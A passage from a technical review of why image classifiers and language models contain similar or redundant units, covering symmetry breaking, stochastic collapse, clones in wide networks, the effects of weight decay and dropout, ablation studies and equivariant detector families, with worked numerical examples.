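| Network | Starting features | What could separate the copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | Random | No copies at the start | 95.77% |
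| ConstNet | Random | No copies at the start | 95.40% |
| ConstNet | Identical | 1% dropout | 95.46% |
| ConstNet | Identical | Rounding differences on the graphics processor | 95.37% |
| ConstNet | Identical | Nothing | 24.79% |

The rounding differences arise because a graphics processor adds numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and each order rounds slightly differently. Units that should receive equal gradients therefore receive very slightly unequal ones. These differences were enough to raise accuracy from 24.79% to 95.37%. Blumenfeld and colleagues conclude that the symmetric state is extremely unstable.

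The copies separated so far that, in almost all layers, the average correlation between units' weights ended close to the value in networks with random starting weights. However, training from the identical start usually ran a few passes behind, sometimes stalled at 10% accuracy, and failed at high learning rates that worked with a random start.

A second network, LeakyNet, shows that copies can survive if the differences between them fade before they spread. Thirteen of its layers could start training either by passing on each unit's value separately or by averaging all units. Accuracy was 94.05% with no averaging layers, 93.47% with three, 87.85% with five and 44.89% with seven. In the networks with five or more, at least one layer still had almost perfectly correlated weights after training.

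Joudaki and colleagues applied the same idea to trained networks. They widened a network by cloning its units, then continued training it on the same task. In fully connected networks, the clones stayed together under ordinary stochastic gradient descent and Adam, but separated under dropout or when the researchers added random noise to the gradients. A single noisy step, with noise about 1% as large as the gradient, was enough to start separating them. In vision transformers, a small disturbance also separated the clones, but they didn't move far apart.

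These experiments don't contradict stochastic collapse, because the two involve different kinds of noise. Batch noise is the same for identical units and disappears as they become alike. Rounding errors, dropout and added gradient noise affect each unit separately, so they remain even when the units are identical. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) likewise recommends adding noise to the gradient to free a network from symmetric settings.

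How strongly training pushes similar units apart probably matters as well. A layer in which all units are identical can represent only one feature, so separating them lowers the loss a lot. Separating two similar units among 512 may lower it only slightly, and batch noise could then outweigh the push. Researchers could test this by copying only a few units in a wide layer and varying the learning rate.

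### What happens with standard settings

Rounding differences are common in ordinary training on graphics processors, so symmetry alone can't preserve copies for long if separating them would lower the loss. Similar units persist in a standard classifier only if something in training keeps pulling them together or the loss is so flat that training doesn't push them apart.

Stochastic collapse could draw similar neurons together. Chen and colleagues used a conventional optimiser, weight decay and image augmentation, and their 100,000-step VGG-16 run was not unusually long, since Blumenfeld and colleagues' 300 passes through the data took about 117,000 steps. But Chen and colleagues' ResNet-18 run was much longer, at a million steps, both of their networks lacked ReLU, and the VGG-16 also lacked batch normalisation. Residual connections also impose stricter conditions for two units to stay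 identical, because the additions tie each unit to units in other blocks. Chen and colleagues suspect this is why the amount of collapse in ResNet-18 varied so much between layers.

Standard training also usually lowers the learning rate towards the end. According to Chen and colleagues' theory, units that were coming together while the learning rate was high may start to separate once it is low, but closer units take longer to separate. Near-copies could then be left over from the high-rate phase. The experiment that lowered the rate late in training counted independent units only before the drop, so it doesn't show how many near-copies survive to the end.

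Researchers could distinguish these accounts using saved checkpoints from an ordinary ReLU network trained on ImageNet. They would take the most similar pairs of units in the finished network and trace the distance between each pair's weights back through training. If condensation caused the similarity, the two units' weights would already be close after the first few passes through the data. If stochastic collapse caused it, the weights would converge gradually while the learning rate was high, and faster in runs with a higher rate.

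## What a network may gain from redundant units

The processes described so far could leave similar units in a layer even if those units did nothing useful. Redundant units may also persist because they lower the network's error or a penalty that training adds to the error.

### Averaging independent errors

Suppose k units each respond with s + e(i), where s is a signal they share and e(i) is unit i's own error, with mean zero and variance σ². If the errors are independent, their sum has a variance of kσ². Averaging divides the sum by k, and therefore its variance by k²:

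variance of the average = kσ² / k² = σ²/k

The signal stays the same, so averaging four units halves the typical size of the error, from σ to σ/2.

These errors are the part of a unit's response that varies between images without tracking the signal, such as a fur detector's weak response to carpet. They aren't random fluctuations, because an ordinary classifier always gives the same response to the same image.

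Exact copies make the same errors, so averaging them does not reduce the error. Averaging units whose errors are positively correlated reduces it less than averaging units whose errors are independent. If each unit's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, averaging four units reduces the variance to 0.4σ², and no number of units can reduce it below 0.2σ².

A single unit can sometimes do the same averaging. If two ReLU units with weights w(1) and w(2) are active on the same images, the average of their responses equals the response of one unit with weights (w(1) + w(2))/2. The task requires separate units only if they are active on different images. Otherwise, averaging helps only because training didn't find the better single unit.

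### Interchangeable groups in wide networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked for this kind of averaging in the last layer before the output. They trained networks of increasing width with weight decay: a five-layer fully connected network that classified MNIST digits as odd or even, Wide-ResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, DenseNet40 (another convolutional design) on CIFAR-10, and ResNet50 on ImageNet.

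In their main experiment, they kept a random set of last-layer units from a wide network, set the others to zero and measured the test error without retraining. They repeated this with 500 random sets of each size. They used an ensemble of 20 networks of the widest size to estimate the lowest error that averaging could reach.

Adding units to a small set quickly narrowed its gap to the ensemble. Above a critical size, the gap shrank more slowly, in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of units kept. In this range, a set of w units had about the same error as a complete network trained with a last layer of w units.

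Doimo and colleagues call a set above the critical size a clone. Each clone could also classify almost all the training images correctly by itself, and weighted sums of its units reconstructed the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly. The small errors that remained were almost uncorrelated between units. Smaller sets left larger, correlated errors, as one would expect if they lacked some features.

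| Task | Units in the last layer | Approximate critical size | Approximate number of clones | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits | 512 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 (Wide-ResNet-28) | 512 | 100 | 5 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 (Wide-ResNet-28) | 1,024 | 200 | 5 | 14 |

The number of clones is the layer's width divided by the critical size, so above that size it grows in proportion to the width. The values are rough, since an appendix gives critical sizes of 64 and 128 for the two CIFAR networks. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) repeats the interpretation that added units first learn new features and, beyond the critical size, copy existing ones.

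However, a clone is a group of units, and its members don't need near-copies elsewhere in the layer. Suppose four units, ignoring ReLU, respond with x, y, x + y and x − y. You can compute all four responses from any two, yet x and y can be uncorrelated. This kind of group redundancy is plausible because the intrinsic dimension in the table is far below the number of units. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe the layer's activation vectors. The study is therefore weak evidence about pairs of similar units, such as GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detectors.

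The 1/√w rate is also ambiguous. Averaging w independent errors reduces their typical size in proportion to 1/√w and their variance in proportion to 1/w. The classification error could follow either rate, depending on how the images lie around the boundaries between classes. Doimo and colleagues note that earlier researchers found the 1/w rate in networks trained without weight decay. The uncorrelated reconstruction errors are more direct evidence of averaging.

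Clones formed only when training was regularised and reached zero training error. When Doimo and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 Wide-ResNet without weight decay, the reconstruction errors stayed correlated and the test error didn't follow the 1/√w rate. On ImageNet, even a ResNet50 with 8,192 last-layer units misclassified about 8% of the training images, and it had no clones. Nanda and colleagues did find that a small share of ResNet50's last layer was nearly enough for some tasks, but they used easier tasks than ImageNet and trained a new readout for each subset.

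The clones also took time to form. In the CIFAR-10 Wide-ResNet, the correlation between reconstruction errors fell until about the 160th pass through the data, when the full network first classified every training image correctly. Random sets of 128 and 256 units reached zero training error over the next 20 passes. Test error fell slightly during those passes and then levelled off.

### Whether the redundancy improves generalisation

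Removing units from a wide network raised its test error even when the remaining units could still fit the training images. The trained readout therefore benefits from the clones. A subset of the units also performed about as well as a complete network of that smaller width, so averaging over clones could account for much of the benefit of width.

However, Doimo and colleagues varied redundancy only through width and weight decay, which also change many other properties of a network. On ImageNet, quadrupling the width of ResNet50 raised its test accuracy from 77.6% to 79.5% without producing clones, so width must also help in other ways. Adding units only to the last layer of a narrow Wide-ResNet left its test error almost unchanged. Widening the earlier layers of a DenseNet lowered its error, even with the last layer fixed at 128 units. Having more last-layer units to average is apparently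 not enough if the earlier layers are too narrow.

Redundancy can also develop in networks that have nothing general to learn. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets and ResNet56s on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. At standard width or above, the networks memorised at least 99% of the labels, and the number of redundant units still more than doubled with each doubling of width. These units may not form clones in Doimo and colleagues' sense, because Casper and colleagues counted them using principal components, not by whether their errors were independent. But the result shows that redundancy by this measure doesn't imply good generalisation.

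Fitting a new readout to a single clone could help estimate how much averaging contributes to the full network's performance. The clone would have nearly all the layer's features but fewer independent errors to average, so any remaining gap to the full network could be attributed, at least roughly, to averaging.

### What weight decay favours

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that weight decay may favour spreading work over several units. Suppose a unit has an outgoing weight of c. If k copies share it equally and their incoming weights stay fixed, the penalty on the outgoing weights falls from c² to

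k · (c/k)² = c²/k

With c = 4, four copies reduce it from 16 to 4.

However, the copies' incoming weights also add to the penalty. If each copy's incoming weight vector has length 1, the total penalty for k units is k + 16/k, which falls from 17 for one unit to 8 for four, then rises to 10 for eight.

Rescaling the weights of a single ReLU unit can reduce the penalty by the same amount. Doubling the incoming weights and bias and halving the outgoing weight leaves the unit's effect unchanged. In the example, both lengths become 2, so the total penalty is 4 + 4 = 8, the same as for four copies.

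More generally, let u be the length of the incoming weights, v the length of the outgoing weights, and c = uv their product, which rescaling doesn't change. The penalty is

u² + v² = (u − v)² + 2uv ≥ 2c

and reaches its minimum of 2c when u = v. If k copies have products c(1), …, c(k) that add up to c, their minimum total is 2c(1) + … + 2c(k) = 2c. The number of copies makes no difference once each unit's weights are balanced.

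When each unit has several outgoing weights, the products add up to c only if the copies' outgoing weights point in the same direction. Suppose two copies have incoming weights of length 1 and outgoing weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their minimum penalty is 2 + 2 = 4. A single merged unit would have outgoing weights of (1, 1), which have a length of about 1.41, so its minimum penalty would be about 2.83. Two copies with outgoing weights of (0.5, 0.5) each would have the same minimum penalty as the merged unit. Weight decay therefore favours copies whose outgoing weights point in the same direction, but it doesn't favour having more or fewer copies.

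Batch normalisation changes this calculation because it rescales each unit's input to ReLU to a standard size. Weight decay can then shrink the incoming weights with almost no effect on the unit's response. A separate number, the gain, sets the size of the response. In the last three rows of the table, c is the gain multiplied by the length of the outgoing weights.

| Setting | Lowest penalty for one unit | Lowest penalty for k copies |
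|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights fixed and not counted | c² | c²/k |
| ReLU unit with both sets of weights penalised and free to rescale | 2c | 2c |
| Batch normalisation with the gain fixed at 1 | c² | c²/k |
| Batch normalisation with a learned, penalised gain | 2c | 2c |
| Batch normalisation with a learned, unpenalised gain | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

The table assumes that no batch normalisation follows the outgoing weights. If batch normalisation does follow them, weight decay can reduce their overall size too without changing what the network computes.

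Copies therefore give a direct saving only if the gain is fixed or something else prevents rescaling. Wide-ResNets normally learn their gains, so this saving probably doesn't explain why Doimo and colleagues found clones only with weight decay. Weight decay might instead make the units' shared signals more prominent by removing whatever is left of the random starting weights that doesn't help the network fit its data. Doimo and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

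### How dropout rewards spreading a signal

Dropout rewards copies more directly. During training, it keeps each unit with probability p, divides the response of a kept unit by p and sets the others to zero. If a unit normally contributes z to a value in the next layer, it contributes z/p when dropout keeps it and 0 otherwise. The average is still z, but dropout adds a variance of

p · (z/p)² − z² = z² · (1 − p)/p

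If k copies contribute z/k each and dropout acts on them independently, the added variance is

k · (z/k)² · (1 − p)/p = (z²/k) · (1 − p)/p

For example, with p = 0.5 and z = 4, a single unit contributes either 8 or 0, which gives a variance of 16. Four copies each contribute either 2 or 0, with a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4, a quarter of the original.

With a squared-error loss, the output variance caused by dropout adds directly to the average training loss, so spreading a signal over several units lowers the loss. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, derived the corresponding penalty for dropout in the last hidden layer and tested it on 1,000 MNIST images. Networks trained with the explicit penalty and networks trained with dropout had similar test accuracy, above 88%, compared with 79% for a network trained with neither.

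A unit can't avoid this penalty by rescaling its weights, because rescaling doesn't change its contribution z. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, proved that in a linear network with one hidden layer, dropout penalises the sum of the squared products of each unit's incoming and outgoing weight lengths, while weight decay, at its minimum, penalises the sum of the unsquared products. Replacing one unit with a product of 4 by four units with products of 1 leaves the sum at 4 but reduces the sum of squares from 16 to 4.

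In the linear networks with the lowest total loss, every hidden unit has the same product. But a linear network can achieve this equal influence without copying units, by rotating its features across them so that each unit holds a different mixture.

With ReLU units, the penalty can favour copies over units that do different work. Suppose two units must together produce 4 on one image and 2 on another. If each unit handles one image, their contributions are (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the sum of squares is 16 + 4 = 20. If both contribute (2, 1), the sum is 5 + 5 = 10. This preference depends on the units sharing a target output, so two copies couldn't replace a cat detector and a car detector whose signals go to different outputs.

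Zhang and Xu also found this grouping in experiments. In small networks whose starting weights normally prevent condensation, dropout made the incoming weights gather in a few directions. Training without dropout on batches of two data points did not have this effect, so gradient noise wasn't enough to cause it in that setting. They also examined two convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, counting weights with a cosine similarity above 0.95 as one direction. Dropout reduced the number of distinct directions in these layers.

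Dropout can also make the errors of similar units more independent. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) analysed a network with two hidden units that learns to imitate a single unit from noisy labels. Without dropout, both units train on the same examples and pick up similar errors. With a keep rate of 0.68, each unit matched the target less closely, but the two units' errors were less correlated and the network's test error was substantially lower. When the labels had no noise, the best keep rate was close to 1, meaning almost no dropout. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) extends the analysis to keep rates that change during training.

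These results are compatible with Joudaki and colleagues' finding that dropout separates exact clones. The penalty is lower when units share a signal, while training them on different random subsets of examples makes their errors differ. Dropout may therefore favour units that are similar but not identical, which averaging also requires. Strong enough dropout can stop units from specialising. Mori and Mignacco found that below a critical keep rate, each unit retains an equal mixture of all the target's features.

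Dropout isn't necessary for redundancy, since Doimo and colleagues found clones in networks trained without it. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet50s on ImageNet with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, and another with a penalty on correlations between units. Neither the dropout rate nor the penalty had much effect on how many last-layer units they could discard. Casper and colleagues found that dropout, weight decay and data augmentation had only modest effects on how the number of redundant units grew with width. Dropout can produce similar units, but these results suggest that it isn't the main reason they are common.

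### What happens when researchers remove units

If redundancy helps networks generalise, we might expect networks that generalise well to tolerate losing units better. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared networks that generalise well with networks that had to memorise because some or all of their training labels were shuffled. They used a fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. They then set more and more units to zero in random order and measured accuracy on the training images, since a network can't generalise from shuffled labels.

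Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly faster as units were removed than those trained on true labels. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that had memorised shuffled labels were also more sensitive to random noise added to all units, so the difference wasn't specific to removing single units.

Networks that weren't forced to memorise also differed in their robustness to ablation. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, the five that generalised best were more robust than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks with different training settings, robustness and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.914. Morcos and colleagues also measured robustness during training on MNIST, and it began to fall when the training and test losses diverged.

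These correlations don't show that the robust networks have more copies. A network can also tolerate the loss of units because it barely uses them, and a network that memorises every label separately probably has to use more of its units. Casper and colleagues' random-label networks support this distinction between copied and barely used units. In the ResNet56s, the number of redundant units always more than doubled when the width doubled, but the number of prunable units did not.

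Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a memorising network could withstand dropout by forming just enough copies for the dropout rate used in training. They trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. All of them lost little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated much faster than those trained on true labels. This fits the prediction, although the researchers didn't look for the copies directly. In CIFAR-10 networks, batch normalisation also made networks more robust to ablation.

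Removing a single unit can barely change a network's average accuracy yet sharply lower its accuracy on particular classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single units from AlexNets and measured how much accuracy fell for each class. In the network trained on scenes, removing a conv5 unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. For more than half of the conv5 units, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

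These losses are evidence that most conv5 units have no complete backup. If another unit carried the same bed signal with similar outgoing weights, removing one of the two would weaken the signal but not eliminate it. The bed unit could still share part of its signal with other units.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the scene network with dropout on half of conv5's units. This greatly reduced the largest drops in accuracy on individual classes when a single unit was removed, as the variance calculation would predict if the network spread class information over more units. But the network's overall accuracy was 2% lower than without this dropout, and fewer conv5 units matched a recognisable concept. Spreading information can therefore protect against missing units without improving the complete network.

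Removing similar units together is a better test for backups, because removing only one leaves the others in place. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped units by their connections or by the correlations between their responses. They removed each group's members within one layer and compared the damage with that from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size. Removing the groups did more damage than removing random ones more often than chance would predict, but the average damage wasn't always greater. The units in the more damaging groups could share a signal, or they could be different detectors that serve the same classes, such as wheel and window detectors for cars.

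## Similar units that do different work

Averaging and dropout both favour keeping several units for one signal. But many similar units may carry different signals, and the usual measures of redundancy may miss the difference. The clearest examples are families of units that detect the same pattern at different orientations or in different colours.

### One detector at ten orientations

The mixed3b layer of InceptionV1 has ten units that detect curves, each at a different orientation. If you rotate an image that excites one of them, its response falls and the response of a neighbouring unit rises. Each unit's tuning curve is roughly bell-shaped and reaches about zero 45 degrees from the unit's preferred orientation. Each unit therefore covers about 90 degrees, and on average 2.5 units cover each orientation. The coverage is uneven, and some of the additional curve directions that Gorton found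 with sparse autoencoders correspond to the gaps.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this pattern equivariance. In symbols,

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

where f(x) lists the family's responses to image x. On the left, g rotates the image, and on the right it reorders the units. Suppose the ten units were evenly spaced, 36 degrees apart, and responded to a curve with (5, 1, 0, …, 0, 1). Rotating the curve by 36 degrees would shift the list by one place, to (1, 5, 1, 0, …, 0). Ten exact copies of the first unit would instead go from ten fives to ten ones.

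Olah and colleagues found similar families throughout InceptionV1. Edge and line detectors also come in many orientations, but these repeat after 180 degrees. Units that detect one hue surrounded by its opposite come in many hues, up to the seventh or eighth layer. In the middle layers, rotated versions become less common and pairs of left-facing and right-facing detectors, such as those for dog snouts, become more common. Some dog-head units also differ in the length of snout they prefer. Circle detectors come in many sizes, but detectors of different sizes are mostly in different layers, so these size differences don't explain similar units within one layer.

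The weights follow the same pattern. Some units detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, with positive weights for fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. This arrangement rotates from one member of the family to the next. Later curve units have positive weights from earlier curve units with the same orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Members of a family therefore differ in both their incoming and outgoing weights. Olah and colleagues chose four curve units with especially clean weights for the curve example, and warn that a family can have missing members or a unit that departs slightly from the pattern.

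Photographs rarely contain clean curves, so synthetic images are a good way to test whether orientation is what distinguishes the units. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares InceptionV1's curve units with units whose weights the researchers wrote by hand. The two sets responded similarly to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. A simple description of the family therefore accounts for much of its behaviour on curves, though it could miss an exception that appears only with photographs.

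Convolution suggests why such families exist. A fully connected network trained on images learns the same edge filter repeatedly at different positions. A convolutional layer applies each filter everywhere, so it has little need for those repeats, but it still has to learn each orientation separately. Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which they forced half the units to have 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. The network learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors. A further test would leave some units unconstrained and check whether they stop learning rotated versions when the architecture already provides them.

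*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) measured rotational equivariance in well-known image classifiers on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Before the layer that pools over all positions, equivariance had little correlation with accuracy, so a network with an orderly family of similar units isn't necessarily better.

### Locating an angle with two overlapping units

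Neighbouring members of a family can look redundant because many curves excite both. Suppose unit A prefers curves at 0 degrees and unit B prefers curves at 30 degrees. For a curve of strength c at angle θ, they respond with

A = c · (1 − |θ| / 60)

B = c · (1 − |θ − 30| / 60)

or with zero if the result is negative. All the curves in the table produce the same response in unit A.

| Strength | Angle | Unit A | Unit B |
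|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −6° | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 15° | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | −15° | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Neither unit's response is enough to determine the angle, because the same response could come from a weak curve near the unit's preferred angle or a stronger curve farther away, on either side. The ratio of the two responses determines the angle whenever both units are active. Between 0 and 30 degrees, A + B is always 1.5c, so c = (A + B)/1.5 and θ = 60 · (1 − A/c). In the first row, c is 1.5/1.5 = 1 and θ is 60 × 0.1 = 6 degrees.

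If curves of equal strength appear at 10% of positions and every orientation is equally likely, the two units have a correlation of about 0.71. Replacing both with their average would give 0.75c at every angle from 0 to 30 degrees, so the next layer could no longer distinguish those angles. Reducing the overlap would lower the correlation but also leave fewer angles at which the next layer could compare the two responses.

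### Pairs of opposite sign

ReLU is another reason that networks learn closely related filters. An edge filter that responds to light above dark produces a negative value for dark above light, which ReLU changes to zero. Detecting both requires two units with opposite weights. If the first filter's value is z, the units respond with ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). Subtracting the second response from the first recovers z, and adding them gives its absolute value. Some units in InceptionV1's second layer detect an edge regardless of which side is darker, and they have positive weights from both members of such pairs.

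In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) looked for pairs of opposite filters in AlexNet. For each filter, they found the filter in the same layer with the lowest cosine similarity to it. In the first layer, these similarities were far more negative than those among random filters. The difference shrank in deeper layers.

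Shang and colleagues call the paired filters redundant because reversing the signs of one filter's weights gives the other. This redundancy is only in the weights. The two units are never active at the same position, so their responses are negatively correlated, and removing either unit would lose information.

To test whether ReLU causes the pairing, Shang and colleagues replaced it with the activation function CReLU, which outputs both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) for every filter. In an ImageNet network with CReLU in its first four layers, the pairs disappeared, and the lowest similarities matched those of random filters. This is strong evidence that the original network learned the pairs to recover what ReLU discards.

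CReLU also lowered the error rate. The CIFAR networks with CReLU had half as many filters, which gave them the same number of responses as the ReLU networks but half as many weights. The ImageNet network kept the same number of filters, so it had slightly more weights.

| Images | Error with ReLU | Error with CReLU |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.20% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.52% | 36.20% |
| ImageNet, CReLU in the first four layers | 41.81% | 39.82% |

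Applying CReLU to the first nine layers of the ImageNet network gave an error of 40.15%, slightly worse than applying it to only the first four. This is consistent with AlexNet having few pairs in its deeper layers.

The next layer also uses the two responses differently. If it used only the absolute value of z, both members of a pair would have the same outgoing weights, with a correlation of 1. In an ImageNet network with CReLU in seven layers, the average correlation between paired weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.46, compared with 0.08 to 0.17 for unpaired responses. Using only the absolute value in the first nine layers raised the error to 43.33%, above that of the ReLU network.

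### Differences on rare stimuli

Two units may also respond similarly to common images but differently to a few rare ones, which barely lowers their correlation over a whole dataset. For example, each unit might respond to one ImageNet category that the other doesn't respond to.

If two similar units each detected a different ImageNet category, sorting the validation images by the difference between the units' responses would reveal this. The validation set has 50 images per category, so the 50 images at one end of the list would all belong to the first unit's category, and the 50 at the other end to the second's. If the units differed only through independent errors, each end would more likely contain a mixture of subjects.

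Gurnee and colleagues suggested that one explanation for apparent duplicates is that the neurons differ on rare features, and they found related examples in language models. Several neurons may respond to the same short string of letters, but some of them respond differently depending on whether the string is a whole word, the start of a longer word or the middle of one. These differences depend on where the string falls in a word, so they aren't just independent errors. The long-snouted and short-snouted dog detectors in InceptionV1 could be a visual counterpart if both respond to ordinary dogs, but confirming that would require comparing their responses to the same images.

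### Similar inputs and different outgoing connections

A difference between two units matters to the network only if later layers use it. Let two units respond with s + d and s − d, where s is the part they share and d is a small difference. A later unit that gives them weights a and b receives

a · (s + d) + b · (s − d) = (a + b) · s + (a − b) · d

With s = 10 and d = 1, the responses are 11 and 9. A later unit with weights of 1 and 1 receives 20, and d cancels. A later unit with weights of 1 and −1 receives 2, which depends only on d. Replacing both responses with their average of 10 would still give the first later unit 20 but would give the second 0.

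If every later unit weights two similar units in the same proportion, the next layer receives only one combination of their responses. It can use both what the responses share and how they differ when the proportions vary. But exact copies can be merged without changing the network's output, whatever their outgoing weights are.

Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons in GPT-2 that are active in similar circumstances but have different effects. Some raise the probability that the next piece of text is a year, while others lower it. The neurons that lower it are far more active when the next piece actually is a year. They suggest that the model combines several imperfect estimates from both groups, so this could be averaging as well as a division of labour.

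In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared the two ways of judging how similar units are. Upstream measures compare how inputs affect the units, and downstream measures compare how the units affect the output.

| Measure | Type | Two units are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | Their responses rise and fall together, or in opposition, across images |
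| Input sensitivity | Upstream | Changes to the same pixels affect both |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | Changes to either affect the same output scores |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | Changing one alters how the loss depends on the other |

Lange and colleagues used each measure with and without correcting for the overall size of each unit's values, which made eight versions. They applied them to 249 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with two hidden layers of 64 units each. For each version, they searched for the division of a layer into groups with the highest modularity score,

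Q = Σ (e(c) − a(c)²)

where e(c) is the share of the layer's total similarity that lies between units inside group c. To find a(c), the similarity of every pair is split equally between its two units, and the group's units are added up. With two equal groups, 40% of the similarity inside each and 20% between them, Q is 2 × (0.4 − 0.5²) = 0.3. If similarity is the same everywhere, Q is about zero.

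The upstream measures mostly produced similar groups, as did the downstream measures, but the two types agreed little with each other. Units that respond alike therefore often fall into different groups when researchers sort them by their effects, so it is risky to infer from responses alone that two units do the same job.

However, the disagreement was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it slightly, so it isn't evidence that training made similar units do different work. The measures also ignore signs, so two units with exactly opposite effects on the output can count as similar. The networks were small and not convolutional, so the same comparison could give a different result in an image classifier with families of detectors.

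The experiment also produced evidence of true duplication. Dropout raised the modularity score more than weight penalties did, while the number of groups barely changed. Lange and colleagues had expected dropout to lower the score by spreading functions across units. They concluded that it made the units within each group behave like near-copies. Differences in what units do therefore can't explain every set of similar units, particularly in networks trained with strong dropout.

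### One car unit or many

If similar units divide up the work, a larger network should have more specialised units, not just more copies of the same ones. Cammarata reports this pattern in the improved versions of InceptionV1 that he trained across a 300-fold range of sizes. One unit in the smaller networks responds to many kinds of car, while the larger networks have several units that each respond to a more specific kind. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's general claim that bigger models learn more specialised neurons.

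He compared separately trained networks, so no single unit split as a network grew, although he describes the broad unit as differentiating into specific ones. The result also depends on his own interpretation of what the units detect.

Specialised units can still be highly correlated. Suppose ImageNet had eight car categories and a larger network had eight car units, each responding with 1 to its own category, 0.8 to the other seven and 0 to everything else. Any two of these units have a correlation of 0.99, because nearly all images contain no car and both units respond strongly to those that do. Yet the unit with the strongest response always indicates the kind of car. The increase in correlated units that Sathish and Sheet found as a small digit classifier became wider is therefore compatible with Cammarata's account.

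In a controlled test, researchers would train several networks of each size from different starting weights, with the same images and training settings. They would choose units by a fixed rule, such as taking every unit whose strongest average response is to a car category, and count how many car categories excite each unit above a set fraction of its maximum. If eight units in the larger network are copies of one broad unit, each will respond to all eight categories, whereas each will respond to fewer if the units have divided the categories among them. Raters who describe the units shouldn't know which network each unit comes from.

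The comparison should also control for accuracy, since a larger network may have narrower units because it has learned the task better. Comparing the small network with an earlier, equally accurate checkpoint of the large one would help separate the effect of size from that of accuracy.

Larger networks don't always contain more near-copies. Gurnee and colleagues found greater similarity between neurons' weights in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2 medium. This is consistent with Cammarata's claim, but the comparison covers only two sizes of language model and doesn't show whether the larger model's neurons are more specialised.

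### Removing units separately and together

Ablation can show whether two units substitute for each other, but only if researchers remove each unit alone and both together. Suppose a later unit recognises a dog when its input reaches a threshold, and each of the two earlier units adds 1 to that input for any dog it detects. The test set has 100 left-facing and 100 right-facing dogs. The table shows how many dogs the network would miss. The last column shows the result when researchers remove one unit and add its outgoing weight to the other's.

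| Pair of units | Threshold | One removed | Both removed | One merged into the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies that detect either pose | 1 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Exact copies that detect either pose | 1.5 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| One left-facing and one right-facing detector | 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Removing both pose detectors does as much damage as removing each one separately and adding the results, whereas for exact copies the joint damage can be larger or smaller than that sum, depending on the threshold. Merging the units is a clearer test, because merging exact copies does no damage at either threshold. It also matters which images the network misses, since all the missed dogs face the same way after either pose detector is removed.

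Researchers have demonstrated this last effect in InceptionV1. When they removed a unit that detects right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right, so the unit's left-facing counterpart was not a complete substitute. Hod and colleagues didn't compare the damage from removing each group with the total damage from removing its members individually.

GoogLeNet's floppy-ear units would be a good test case for combining these measurements. Researchers could render the same dog with ears of different lengths and droopiness, record each unit's response, and check whether the next layer weights the units in different proportions. They could then merge pairs of units and see whether any new errors involve particular kinds of ear. If the units are true duplicates, their responses should differ only in scale across all the renderings, and merging them should cause no new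 errors.
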